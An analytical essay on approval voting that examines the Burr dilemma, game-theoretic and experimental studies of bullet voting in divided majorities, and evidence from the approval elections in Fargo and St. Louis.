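Retaliation is much safer when C is weak. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) gives an example with ten voters, seven of whom prefer Jill and three Jack. Five of Jill's supporters also approve Jack, while Jack's supporters vote only for him, so Jack wins by eight votes to seven. If two of those five dropped Jack, Jill would win by seven to six. They could do this without risking a win for Harry, the third candidate, because nobody supports him. FairVote expects voters who lose this way to learn to bullet vote by the next election.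 Doing so would be dangerous in the running electorate, where C has 40 votes.

### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each would like the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. The two camps face a similar choice. Suppose each camp values its favourite at 10, the other camp's candidate at 6 and C at 0. Suppose also that the voters in each camp who approve both candidates act together. The first number in each cell is the result's value to A's camp, and the second is its value to B's camp.

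| | B's camp keeps approving A | B's camp drops A |
|---|---|---|
| **A's camp keeps approving B** | B wins (6, 10) | B wins (6, 10) |
| **A's camp drops B** | A wins (10, 6) | C wins (0, 0) |

The honest ballots are not stable, because A's camp gains 4 by dropping B if B's camp keeps approving A. But it loses 6 if B's camp also drops A. A's camp should therefore keep approving B if it thinks B's camp is more than 40 percent likely to drop A.

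B's camp has less to gain from bullet voting, since the honest ballots already elect B. Its only reason to drop A is to deter or undo a campaign by A's camp. Once all 24 of A's supporters have committed to dropping B, full retaliation would turn a result worth 6 to B's camp into one worth nothing. The threat works better in advance, because if A's camp believes that at least 9 of B's supporters will vote for B alone, it expects A to get at most 39 votes, too few to win even if A's supporters bullet vote.

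When A and B are level, both camps are equally tempted to bullet vote. Suppose all 60 of their supporters approve both A and B, and C's supporters approve only C. A and B tie at 60 votes each, which is worth 8 to either camp. A camp that drops the other's candidate gets 10 if the other camp still approves both, but if both camps do it, C wins. If neither camp can predict the other, the game theory solution is for each to drop the rival one time in four. C would then win one election in 16.

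### The Burr dilemma

Nagel (2007), in *The Burr dilemma in approval voting*, named this problem after Aaron Burr, who ran in the US presidential elections of 1796 and 1800. Smith and Smith, who favour a different reform, reproduce his statement of it. Two candidates who appeal to the same group both maximise their votes when everyone in the group approves both. But if neither gets votes from outside the group, they can then at best tie for first place. Each therefore has a reason to ask some supporters for bullet votes. If both succeed, a third candidate may beat them, and a "retaliatory spiral" makes this more likely. In the extreme case, Nagel argued, the group ends up voting as it would under plurality.

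Nagel's evidence came from the Electoral College, whose members originally cast two equal votes each. The candidate with the most votes became president and the runner-up became vice president. In 1796 the Federalists supported John Adams for president and Thomas Pinckney for vice president, against Thomas Jefferson and Burr. FairVote, drawing on Nagel, recounts that Adams's backers feared Pinckney would tie or beat Adams if every Federalist elector voted for both. They asked some electors not to vote for Pinckney but couldn't coordinate how many, and too many left him out. Adams won with 71 votes, but Jefferson came second with 68 and Pinckney third with 59.

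To win both offices in the intended order, the Federalists had to give Pinckney exactly ten or eleven more votes without taking any from Adams or adding any to Jefferson. Pinckney needed ten more to pass Jefferson, and twelve more would have tied him with Adams.

In 1800 Jefferson's electors made the opposite mistake. All 73 of them voted for both Jefferson and Burr, who tied, and the House of Representatives took seven days and 36 ballots to choose Jefferson. He would have won outright, with Burr second, if one to seven of these electors had withheld their votes from Burr without giving them to Adams, who had 65 votes. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, gave electors a separate vote for each office.

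According to the part of Nagel's abstract that Smith and Smith quote, the tie resulted less from miscalculation than from "a strategic tension built into approval ...". This election is limited evidence for that claim, because the vice presidency created much of the tension. Jefferson's electors wanted Burr to finish second, but second place doesn't matter in an election for a single office. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* also notes that electors could approve at most two candidates. It says the limit probably made no difference in 1800 but may have in 1796, when there were 13 candidates.

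The 1796 election is the better example, since electors did withhold votes from their second choice and their party lost the vice presidency as a result. Their favourite still became president. Neither election is a case of two allied candidates both losing to their shared opponent.

### Would ranked ballots avoid the problem?

Nagel urged researchers to pay more attention to ranked ballots, especially instant runoff and the Coombs rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last-place rankings. Smith and Smith quote Rob Richie of FairVote as saying that Nagel had previously preferred approval voting.

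Instant runoff protects A's and B's camps from this trap. In the running example, it eliminates B and then elects A. A supporter of A can rank B second without hurting A, so the two camps have no reason to withhold support from each other. C can't win as long as each camp ranks the other's candidate above C.

But C's supporters then have a dilemma of their own, because A is their last choice. If seven of them ranked B first, B would have 34 votes and A and C would have 33 each. B would beat whichever of them remained after the next elimination. *Phenomenon like "Burr Dilemma" for IRV (instant runoff voting)* makes the same point with an invented electorate of 59 voters:

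- 20 rank Hamilton, Jefferson, Burr
- 10 rank Jefferson, Hamilton, Burr
- 29 rank Burr, Jefferson, Hamilton

Jefferson is eliminated, and Hamilton beats Burr by 30 votes to 29. If ten of Burr's supporters vote for Jefferson instead, Burr is eliminated and Jefferson wins, which all of Burr's supporters prefer to a win for Hamilton. But the ten have to desert their favourite, as they would under plurality. In an approval election they could approve both Jefferson and Burr.

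The Coombs rule does worse in the running example. With honest rankings, it eliminates C, whom 60 voters rank last, and B beats A by 67 to 33. Suppose 21 of A's supporters try to stop B by ranking B last, below C. A then has the most last places, 40, and is eliminated first. C goes on to beat B by 61 to 39. A's camp could elect its own last choice without retaliation from B's camp. This result supports Smith and Smith's description of the rule as "a complete disaster for strategic voters".

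Nagel's argument therefore best supports instant runoff as a protection against both camps withdrawing support from each other's candidates. It doesn't show that ranked ballots generally make voters' decisions easier.

### Promises, polls and later elections

Smith and Smith accept that Nagel has found a real weakness. Their main reply is that Burr and Jefferson finished first and second, so the election that gave the dilemma its name involved no destructive spiral. In a collection of past elections, they found only one, in Portugal in 1986, where approval voting would probably have failed this way. They found three where instant runoff would have failed in its own way, but they admit that so few cases prove little.

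Accounts differ on what Burr did after the tie. FairVote says he unexpectedly decided to compete for the presidency. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* says he told Congress he did not want it and encouraged members to choose Jefferson. Either way, the conflict came after the votes that produced the tie.

*"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system* adds two arguments about how voters would respond. Better polls would show that C was a threat, which would give the supporters of A and B a reason to approve both. C's supporters can also be strategic, and if they think the race is between A and B, they should approve whichever of the two they prefer as well as C.

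In the running electorate, C's supporters could still help B win in this way, as they could after a one-sided campaign. But they will do so only if they think C has no chance, and they have good reason not to if they see that C is about to win. The reply also fails when C's supporters dislike A and B equally, because they gain nothing by choosing between them.

Ossipoff, who supports approval voting, argues that the camps can also cooperate. Parties or candidates can promise not to ask for bullet votes against each other. A campaign would struggle to break such a promise secretly, since supporters and the media would talk about it. The other camp could then refuse to help in the next election, following a tit-for-tat strategy in which each camp does whatever the other did last time.

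These incentives are plausible for two parties that expect to compete again. They are weaker for a candidate who is running for the last time, or when winning once matters more than future help. Tit-for-tat can also prolong the conflict, because a camp that mistakes honest bullet votes for a betrayal may retaliate, and the other camp may do the same.

Ossipoff also suggests a compromise that a whole camp can use. Each supporter draws a numbered slip from a bag and approves the second choice only if the number is low enough. If each of the 24 voters in A's camp approved B with probability one third, B would get about 43 votes, behind A's 48 but ahead of C's 40. There is about an 83 percent chance that B's total would fall between 41 and 47. In that range, A wins if B's camp doesn't retaliate, and C can't win even if it does.

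This is much safer than asking all 24 to drop B, provided the polls are accurate enough to indicate the right probability. Ossipoff himself describes the choice as guesswork. Smith and Smith would build the same flexibility into the ballot through range voting, in which voters score each candidate, for example from 0 to 99. A supporter of A could then give A 99 and B 97, which helps both against C and still favours A slightly.

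### Why voters who expect C to win would not let it happen

Myerson and Weber examined a divided majority in which A and B each have 30 percent of the voters and C has 40 percent. In Weber's account, supporters of A and B value their favourite at 10, the other majority candidate at 9 and C at 0, while supporters of C value C at 10 and the other two at 0.

Approval voting has three equilibria, in which the vote totals are consistent with voters' beliefs about near-ties. In all three, C's supporters vote only for C.

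| Equilibrium | A's camp (30) | B's camp (30) | Votes for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads | All approve A only | All approve B and A | 60, 30, 40 |
| B leads | All approve A and B | All approve B only | 30, 60, 40 |
| Three-way race | 10 approve both; 20 approve A only | 10 approve both; 20 approve B only | 40, 40, 40 |

If the two majority camps follow the leader rule when A or B leads and C is second, the trailing camp also approves the leader to keep C out, while the leader's own camp approves only the leader.

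In the three-way race, some supporters of A and B cast one of their two admissible ballots and some cast the other, so they must be indifferent between the two. Because they value their second choice at 9, this happens when a near-tie between A and B seems nine times as likely as one between either of them and C. The number of voters who approve both A and B depends on the sizes of the camps, not on these values, because A and B each need 10 extra votes to reach 40.

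No equilibrium makes C the sole likely winner. Suppose voters expected C to finish clearly ahead of both A and B. Any near-tie for first place would then almost certainly involve C, so all 60 supporters of A and B should approve both. A and B would get 60 votes each, well ahead of C, which contradicts the expectation.

The argument doesn't work under plurality. If A and B are tied behind C, a supporter of A can help B against C only by giving up a vote for A against C. Nobody has a good reason to switch, so C can win with 40 votes while A and B get 30 each, as everyone expected.

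The same argument applies to the running electorate, where A's and B's camps also have 60 voters between them. C can win with 40 votes to 35 and 33 only if some of these voters misjudge the race, or care more about punishing the other camp than about stopping C. Equilibrium theory therefore answers part of Nagel's argument, because it rules out a last-choice win that everyone expects. It does not rule out one caused by late withdrawals or by each camp's belief that the other will give way.

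Hawaii's 2010 special election for a US House seat shows roughly how many voters would have to make this mistake. Under plurality, the Republican Charles Djou won with 39.4 percent, while the Democrats Colleen Hanabusa and Ed Case got 30.8 and 27.6 percent. FairVote thinks Djou would probably have won an approval election too, because the two Democrats' supporters were so hostile to each other. If no other voters had approved a second candidate, Hanabusa would have needed approval from just over 31 percent of Case's supporters to overtake Djou, and Case would have needed it from just over 38 percent of hers. Djou would therefore have won only if at least three-fifths of the voters in each Democratic camp had cast bullet votes.

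### When the majority disagrees about facts

The supporters of A and B may want the same things but disagree about which candidate would deliver them. Bouton and Castanheira (2008) model this case in *One Person, Many Votes*. Majority voters get a payoff of 1 if the better of A and B wins, 0 if the other one does, and −1 if C wins. Each voter has some information about which of the two is better but knows it may be wrong.

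Such voters don't want either majority candidate to get too far ahead, because the result would then no longer reflect what other voters know. When one majority candidate has a large lead, they approve both, which narrows the gap and keeps C behind. They bullet vote only when the two majority candidates are fairly level and C is not a threat. In a large electorate, this leads to a single equilibrium in which the better candidate is almost certain to win.

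Bouton and Castanheira conclude that Nagel's evidence doesn't extend to large electorates, since voters who lean towards different candidates would always have a reason to depart from a strategy of approving both. Their argument addresses ties like the one in 1800, but it addresses the danger of retaliation only for voters who might change their minds. The result still holds if a small enough share of voters have fixed preferences, but all voters do in the electorate in our running example.

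### Divided majorities in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) tested these predictions by paying people according to who won. Groups of 14 students at the University of Iowa held eight elections in a row. Everyone knew how many voters of each type there were and what each type would earn.

| Voters | Number | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
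|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| B's supporters | 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| C's supporters | 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

If everyone voted only for their favourite, C would win with six votes, while A and B would get four each. In every approval equilibrium, four of the eight majority voters approve both A and B. In the equilibrium with a three-way race, two voters from each camp do this, and all three candidates tie at six votes. In the other equilibria, one whole camp approves both A and B, and the other approves only its favourite.

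Forsythe and colleagues ran 48 approval elections without polls. C won five of them outright, each by a single vote, tied for first place in nine and lost the other 34. For C to lose, A or B normally needed seven votes, so at least three of the four voters in one majority camp had to approve both A and B. Together, the 48 results imply that at least about a third of the majority voters did so. The estimate is rough because some of the results are possible only if a few participants wasted their votes.

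Another 48 elections each followed a poll in which participants cast trial ballots. C won two of these elections outright, again by one vote. The polls were a poor guide to the result, as the leader won outright in only 23 of the 43 elections where the poll had a single leader. C led five polls but lost four of the elections that followed and tied in the other. This pattern would be expected if majority voters saw C's lead as a warning and responded by approving both majority candidates.

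Under plurality, polls helped voters choose which majority candidate to support. If one of the two led the poll, that candidate nearly always won or tied. The two were level in four polls, and C won three of those elections and tied in the fourth.

In *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, Granic (2016) added a fourth candidate, a compromise who was nobody's favourite but everybody's second choice. Each group at the University of Konstanz had seven voters. Three supported the minority's candidate, and the other four were split evenly between two majority candidates. Voters earned 100 points if their favourite won and 80 if the compromise candidate did. Majority voters earned 40 if the minority's candidate won. In half of the sessions, participants knew one another's preferences. In the rest, they knew only their own and the results of earlier elections.

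The table gives the share of elections that the minority's candidate won in the two experiments, counting a tie as a fraction of a win.

| Experiment | Approval | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues, no polls | 19.1% | 26.0% | 9.7% |
| Forsythe and colleagues, polls | 14.6% | 19.8% | 11.1% |
| Granic, preferences known | 17% | 35% | 7% |
| Granic, preferences unknown | 24% | 47% | 9% |

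The approval figures are close, perhaps because the minority was 43 percent of voters in both experiments. In both, approval voting did better than plurality but worse than the Borda count. Its advantage over plurality is less certain in the Iowa experiment, where a comparison of plurality with the other two methods narrowly missed statistical significance. Plurality did worse in Granic's experiment than in the Iowa one. In Granic's, majority voters had more candidates to choose from and had to abandon their favourite to support the compromise.

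Granic found that the compromise candidate won 75 percent of approval elections when participants knew one another's preferences and 62 percent when they did not, compared with 54 and 9 percent under plurality. Voters must often have approved more than one candidate under approval voting. If everyone approved their favourite, the minority's candidate had at least three votes, so the compromise candidate needed at least four to win outright. For that to happen, at least four of the seven voters had to approve two or more candidates.

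Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, tested the case where majority voters share a goal but have different information. As their theory predicted, more participants approved both majority candidates when the minority was larger, since the minority's candidate was then a greater threat. But fewer did so than predicted. Many participants always approved both, and many others always voted only for the candidate their information favoured. The increase in approvals of both candidates came mainly from a change in the sizes of these two groups.

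Majority voters still earned more under approval voting than under plurality in every version of the experiment. With a large minority, they also settled into an equilibrium faster. So a camp may not need most of its members to respond to a threat from C, as long as enough of them always approve both.

In contrast to the other experiments, a 2015 study by Bassi with students at New York University found plurality less manipulable and more socially efficient than approval voting, as Butler and Lin (2020) report in *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System*. This doesn't directly contradict the other results, because a method can keep out the minority's candidate and still often fail to elect the candidate who benefits voters most. The Iowa experiment could not detect that kind of failure, because its two majority candidates were worth the same to the group.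 Granic's experiment could, but its compromise candidate was worth 80 points to everyone, which made cooperation unusually attractive.

Repetition did lead to cooperation of the kind Ossipoff describes, but under plurality. In two of the six Iowa groups that held plurality elections after polls, the majority voters took turns electing A and B. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, had already seen majority candidates alternate this way when there were polls. Participants in the Iowa approval elections didn't know who else was in their group, and no candidate asked them for bullet votes. C's wins there came from individual voters misjudging one another, without the organised retaliation that worried Nagel.

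## What bullet-vote instructions and vote totals leave out

"Approve only A" is easy to remember, but it gives every supporter the same advice, even though each supporter's best ballot depends on how much they like B and on which candidates are likely to tie for first place.

Suppose the 24 voters in A's camp who approve B all value A at 10 and C at 0, but eight value B at 6, eight at 8 and eight at 9. The table gives each group's best ballot in three situations. In the first two, polls show the honest totals, with a standard deviation of 5 votes in the first and 10 in the second. In the third, A has lost so much support that a near-tie between A and B is only half as likely as one between B and C.

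| Value of B | Break-even ratio | A–B near-tie 18 times as likely as B–C | 2.9 times as likely | Half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | A | A | A and B |
| 8 | 4 | A | A and B | A and B |
| 9 | 9 | A | A and B | A and B |

The instruction to bullet-vote suits all 24 voters when the polls are precise, only eight when the polls are rough, and none once the race is between B and C.

A similar calculation applies when A's supporters act together, even though twelve of them can elect A when one cannot. Dropping B only lowers B's total, so the campaign can change the winner only from B to A or from B to C. A supporter who values B at 9 gains 1 in the first case and loses 9 in the second. This supporter should want the campaign to go ahead only if it is more than nine times as likely to replace B with A as with C.

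Better advice need not be much longer. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, simulated voters who approve every candidate worth more than the expected value of the election, which is the average of the candidates' values weighted by their chances of winning. For a supporter of A on the scale above, this means approving B when B is worth more than

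**10 × A's chance of winning / (A's chance + C's chance).**

B's own chance of winning doesn't affect the cut-off. For a voter who rates A at 10 and C at 0, the cut-off is 7.5 if A is three times as likely to win as C, and 2.5 if C is three times as likely to win as A. The rule is rougher than a calculation based on near-ties, but a campaign could tell voters in one sentence to approve B too if they like B nearly as much as A, or if C looks more likely to win than A.

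### What a campaign can't learn from the totals

A's campaign needs 12 supporters to drop B, so it has to know whether at least 12 voters rank A first and also approve B. Published totals don't provide that number. If 100 people voted and A and B received 48 and 59 votes, the two totals add up to 107, so at least 7 voters approved both. At most 48 did, since A had only 48 votes. In general, if n people vote and A and B receive a and b votes,

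**max(0, a + b − n) ≤ voters who approve both ≤ min(a, b).**

If nobody cast a blank ballot, adding C's total lowers the upper limit only from 48 to 47. The three candidates received 147 votes from 100 voters, so at most 47 voters approved more than one candidate.

The totals do show how many bullet votes there were. With three candidates, every admissible ballot approves one or two of them, so 47 voters approved two and the other 53 cast bullet votes. But the totals are consistent with any number of bullet votes for A from 1 to 41, and the true number is 9.

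A full record of the ballots would show that 39 voters approved both A and B, but not that 24 of them rank A first and 15 rank B first. From the ballots alone, A's camp could have as few as 9 members or as many as 48. If fewer than 12 of those 39 voters ranked A first, the campaign would fail even if all its supporters complied.

To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people how they rank the candidates and whom they would approve, then publish how many gave each combination of answers. The campaign would also want to know how strongly its supporters prefer A to B, and how many of C's supporters might also approve B in response. The pollster should ask before the campaign starts, because supporters may later repeat the instruction instead of giving their own view.

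Joint approvals also affect how precisely the poll measures B's lead over A. In a random sample of 1,000 voters from an electorate like this one, the 95 percent margin of error on that 11-point lead would be about 3.3 points. It would be about 6 points if only 7 percent of voters approved both candidates, and about 2 points if 47 percent did. Voters who approve both don't affect the lead, so the more of them there are, the less the lead varies between samples. Readers who see only the totals can't work out this margin. The margin matters to A's campaign, which wants between 12 and 18 bullet votes per hundred voters because fewer would leave B ahead and more could put B behind C.

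### What the public loses

If everyone in both camps bullet votes, C wins with 40 votes to B's 35 and A's 33. A reader would conclude from these totals that about a third of voters approve of B, although 59 of the 100 do. Even the full ballot record would be misleading, because it would contain no ballots approving both A and B, where there were 39 before the campaigns.

The damage may last beyond the election. Journalists and donors may treat B as a 35-percent candidate, pollsters may use the result to check their samples, and voters may rely on it when deciding whether to approve B next time. Under the leader rule, a supporter of A who sees C in first place and B in second would approve B, which helps to correct the error. But voters who give less weight to candidates with a poor chance of winning, as in the threshold model that Scheuerman and colleagues fitted to their experiment, would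 become less likely to approve B.

Wolk and colleagues tested a similar case in simulations where strategic voters rely on an approval poll. In one version, nearly all the voters in that poll approved only their favourite, and the results were broadly similar to those of the main simulations. This is some reassurance about the average election, but each simulation covers a single contest, so it leaves out the possibility that a candidate with a misleadingly low total loses funding or decides not to run again.

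A ballot that records both rankings and approvals could preserve more of the information. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, argue that the two are different kinds of information and that "one cannot be derived from the other". They write a voter's ranking and approvals on one line, with a bar after the last approved candidate. In this notation, A's camp consists of 24 voters with A B | C and 9 with A | B C. A ranked ballot would not distinguish these two groups. An approval ballot would, but it would not distinguish the 24 from the 15 members of B's camp with B A | C, because both groups approve A and B.

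Under a proposal called preference approval voting, voters rank all the candidates and also mark which ones they approve. If two or more candidates have majority approval, the winner is the one a majority prefers to each of the others in that group. If there is no such candidate, or if fewer than two have majority approval, the candidate with the most approvals wins.

A's campaign could still win under these rules if 12 supporters withdrew their approval of B. Nobody would then have majority approval, and A would win by 48 votes to 47. But as long as voters ranked the candidates honestly, the public could see from the published rankings that 67 of the 100 prefer B to A.

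Rankings alone leave out just as much, because they don't show which candidates a voter would approve. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, voters ranked the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Mark Begich. Peltola won by instant runoff, although Begich was the Condorcet winner. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And the Center Squeeze*, used the ballot records to work out how an approval election could have gone. She assumed that voters would approve their first choice but not their last, and that those who ranked only one candidate would approve nobody else. It remained uncertain whether the other voters would approve their second choice.

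| Candidate | Fewest possible approvals (thousands) | Most possible approvals (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 76 | 95 |
| Palin | 59 | 91 |
| Begich | 54 | 136 |

Peltola, Begich or Palin could have won under approval voting, though Palin would have needed an unlikely combination of ballots. If voters were equally likely to approve their second choice however they ranked the candidates, Begich would have overtaken Peltola once about 35 percent of voters with a second choice approved it. Clelland equates this with 1.35 approvals per ballot. She thinks Peltola would probably have won, partly because three-candidate races in St. Louis averaged only 1.1 or 1.2 approvals per ballot. But almost 30 percent of the Alaskan voters ranked no second choice, so the threshold across all ballots is about 1.25, and the race would have been harder to predict than she suggests.

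### Bullet votes as a measure of strategy

*Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) defines bullet voting as "a form of strategic voting" in which a voter intends to give the other candidates no points. Ballots don't record that intention, though researchers and campaigners often treat the share of bullet votes as a measure of strategic voting.

In *The Troubling Record of Approval Voting at Dartmouth*, Dennis, who campaigns for ranked ballots, draws this inference from student elections at Dartmouth. He had only the vote totals and the number of ballots, so he calculated limits on the number of bullet votes. In 2012, five candidates for student president received 2,734 votes on 2,239 ballots. The 495 extra votes came from at most 495 voters, so at least 1,744 voters, or 78 percent, approved only one candidate.

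The arithmetic is sound if nobody cast a blank ballot, but it doesn't support Dennis's conclusion that voters in competitive elections "strategize and bullet vote". Some students may have liked only one candidate, or known only one. Dennis also remarks that if 32 percent was a ceiling on the winner's support, the winner could have lost to every rival head to head. This fits poorly with his claim about strategy, because if many students withheld approvals for tactical reasons, the 32 percent understates how many found the winner acceptable.

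Voters who mark only one candidate give various reasons. The City of Minneapolis' *2013 Post Election Survey Summary Results* includes answers from 142 people who marked only a first choice on a ranked ballot. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not ranking anyone else | Share |
|---|---|
| Didn't know enough about the other candidates | 61% |
| Will always pick one candidate | 47% |
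| Wanted to give their favourite an advantage | 38% |
| Found none of the other candidates acceptable | 36% |
| Didn't understand that part of the ballot | 35% |
| Didn't know they could rank candidates | 12% |

More of these voters cast a bullet vote because they didn't know the other candidates than because they wanted to help their favourite. The second group was mistaken if they were using instant runoff, where ranking a second choice cannot hurt the first. An approval voter has better grounds for casting a bullet vote to help a favourite, so the share of voters giving each reason could be quite different in an approval election. Otis and Zawora, in *Rate of "Bullet Voting" Depends on Candidate Strength*, suggest that voters' use of rankings also depends partly on messages from candidates and parties and on whether their favourite is a front-runner.

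*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) reserves the term "dogmatic bullet voting" for people who support only their favourite, whatever they think of the others and whatever the strategic incentives. This excludes voters whose bullet vote expresses their opinions well or who have a strategic reason for it. In A's camp, it excludes the 9 honest bullet voters and the 24 who might drop B to help A. A dogmatic voter would approve only A even if B were nearly as good and C were about to win.

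Ogren tested the effect of dogmatic voters by simulating elections in which a randomly chosen 29 percent of voters behave this way. The figure comes from FairVote's finding that a median of 71 percent of voters in ranked elections rank more than one candidate. It probably overstates dogmatism, since the Minneapolis answers suggest that some people who mark one candidate find the others unacceptable.

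The other 71 percent of Ogren's voters also cast bullet votes when that best expresses their opinions. They approve any candidate whose value is at least 40 percent of the way from the average candidate's to their favourite's. In a three-candidate race where A is worth 10 and C is worth 0, they approve B only if B is worth at least 7.5. If B's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, three-quarters of them cast bullet votes. Including the dogmatic voters, about 82 percent of all voters cast bullet votes, none of them for strategic reasons. That share is higher than Dennis's minimum for Dartmouth in 2012.

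The count of strategic bullet votes also depends on how the researcher defines an honest vote. Under Weber's rule for voters without information, the cut-off in the same race is 5. A voter who values B at 6 and approves only A is therefore voting honestly under Ogren's rule, but is withholding an honest approval under Weber's.

### What goes wrong in a simulation

Strategic voters sometimes approve more than one candidate, so a simulation that equates strategy with bullet voting can predict the wrong winner. In the running example, C wins if all the strategic voters vote only for their favourites. If they follow the leader rule instead, repeated polls lead A's supporters to approve B as well, and B, the Condorcet winner, wins. Someone who ran only the first simulation would conclude that strategic voting keeps B from winning.

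The difference is larger when there are more candidates. Wolk and colleagues simulated six-candidate elections and tested bullet voting separately from raising or lowering the approval threshold. They measured how much each strategy gains for the voter whose change of ballot finally alters the result. The most rewarding approval strategy was to approve the preferred front-runner and everyone the voter likes more, which gained this voter about 10 percent of the difference in value between their favourite and an average candidate. A voter whose preferred front-runner is their third choice would approve three candidates this way, so a count of bullet votes would miss the strategy.

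Durand, Macé and Núñez avoid the problem in their three-candidate model by letting strategic voters approve either one candidate or two. They add expressive voters separately to check their results.

Dogmatic and strategic voters also give candidates different incentives. Ogren measured these by slightly changing one group's opinion of a candidate and checking whether the winner changed. Under approval voting with sincere voters, candidates gained most by appealing to people with a middling view of them. Under plurality, they gained most by appealing to people who already liked them, and approval voting would create the same incentives if everybody bullet voted. With 29 percent dogmatic voters, candidates under approval voting had somewhat more reason to court people who already liked them, but people with a middling view still mattered most.

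When voters acted strategically, taking account of the polls, candidates under plurality and instant runoff had much more reason to appeal to their opponents' supporters than when voters were sincere. A model that represents strategic voters as dogmatic ones would not show this change.

Ogren's random choice of dogmatic voters is also a limitation, because voters who mark one candidate may be concentrated in particular camps. In Clelland's Alaskan data, 36 percent of voters who put Palin first ranked nobody else, compared with 31 percent of Peltola's and 21 percent of Begich's. Spreading bullet votes evenly across the electorate removes such differences, and a bullet-voting campaign in A's camp alone would make them larger.

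## What real approval elections show about bullet voting

Two American cities have used approval voting in public elections: Fargo, North Dakota, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and St. Louis, Missouri, since 2021. The table shows the smallest possible share of bullet votes in each race, calculated as Dennis did for Dartmouth's student elections and assuming that nobody left the race blank.

| Race | Candidates | Ballots | Approvals | Approvals per ballot | Bullet votes, at least |
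|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 (two seats) | 7 | 23,819 | 42,855 | 1.80 | 20% |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | about 17,500 | 23,950 | 1.37 | 63% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 4 | 44,571 | 69,661 | 1.56 | 44% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 48,908 | 1.40 | 60% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 33,667 | 41,403 | 1.23 | 77% |
| St. Louis Ward 3, 2025 | 3 | 1,624 | 2,065 | 1.27 | 73% |
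| St. Louis Ward 11, 2025 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,306 | 1.13 | 87% |

Felix Sargent, who has compiled 38 approval races on the site approval.vote, puts the overall average at 1.3 approvals per ballot. Bullet voting is therefore common, but as the previous section explained, its frequency does not show how much of it is strategic.

### Fargo

Fargo's voters adopted approval voting in 2018 with more than 63 percent in favour. According to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026), the winners of two city commission seats in 2016 received only 15 and 16 percent of the vote.

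Fargo's first approval election, in June 2020, filled two commission seats. John Strand and Arlette Preston won, and many reports said that more than half the voters had approved each of them. Institute H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) traced this claim to a preliminary count of 18,805 ballots and used precinct records to show that the true number was 23,819. Raleigh (2020) now gives corrected approval shares of 44 and 42 percent in *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election*.

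Fargo's old rules already let voters choose two candidates when two seats were open, and in 2018 they chose 1.6 on average. The rise to 1.8 was modest, but the race for the second seat was close. The vote shares in approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020), which still use the preliminary count, imply that Preston finished about 700 votes ahead of Tony Grindberg.

In Fargo's 2022 mayoral election, the incumbent, Tim Mahoney, received 9,755 approvals. Preston had 4,837, Shannon Roers Jones 3,741 and Hukun Dabar 2,729, according to Smith (2022), in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*. Smith put Mahoney's approval at 65 percent, but that figure also rests on a ballot count that is too low. Mahoney's approval is about 56 percent using the corrected average of 1.37 approvals per ballot from Hamlin and Raleigh (2022), in *Fargo's Second Approval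 Voting Election Runs Smoothly*.

FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* reports that several candidates for mayor told supporters to vote for one person. When Mahoney announced his campaign, he predicted that "every candidate says just vote once", because a single vote has more power. Roers Jones warned that voting for more candidates dilutes a vote's impact.

This was better advice for Mahoney's supporters than for those of Roers Jones. Mahoney won easily, so his supporters didn't need a second choice. Roers Jones finished third, so under the leader rule her supporters should also have approved whichever of Mahoney and Preston they preferred. Smith makes the same point about Dabar's supporters, who had no say between the two leaders if they voted only for Dabar.

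Other campaigns took the opposite approach. Denise Kolpack finished first among 15 candidates for two commission seats that year. Kolpack (2025) testified to the state legislature that she had asked voters to add her to their lists if they had heard something they liked. Hamlin and Raleigh report that Jed Limke, who led the campaign for approval voting, noticed canvassers promoting more than one candidate. Voters approved an average of 2.90 candidates in the commission race, about twice as many as in the mayoral race on the same day.

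Legislators who opposed approval voting had a different complaint from FairVote's. Representative Ben Koppelman, who sponsored bills to ban it, told MPR News that it elects "candidates that pander to the middle" and argued that voters across the state should have the same rights. The governor vetoed his first bill in 2023 as an intrusion on local control, but a new governor signed a ban in 2025. Mahoney (2025) had asked legislators to reject the ban or exempt Fargo, arguing that approval voting let a city with crowded races avoid the cost of runoffs. In June 2026 Fargo returned to choose-one voting for a mayoral race with five candidates.

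### What Fargo's bullet voters said

The most direct evidence of why people bullet vote comes from a telephone survey that the polling firm Triton conducted for opponents of approval voting after the 2020 election. Of the respondents who voted for only one candidate, 30 percent gave strategic reasons and 57 percent said the vote reflected their sincere opinion.

RCV for Colorado, a group that campaigns for ranked ballots, cited the survey in comments to Colorado's secretary of state as evidence that Fargo's voters had voted strategically. Its comments include neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The margin of error on the 30 percent depends on the sample size, and would be about 6 points if 200 bullet voters had answered. The wording matters because a voter who says "I wanted my candidate to win" could count as either sincere or strategic, depending on the answer choices.

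Even taken at face value, the survey indicates that most of these bullet votes were not strategic. The strategic share is also no higher than in the City of Minneapolis survey, where 38 percent of single-choice voters wanted to give their favourite an advantage. However, that survey covered ranked ballots, and respondents could give several reasons.

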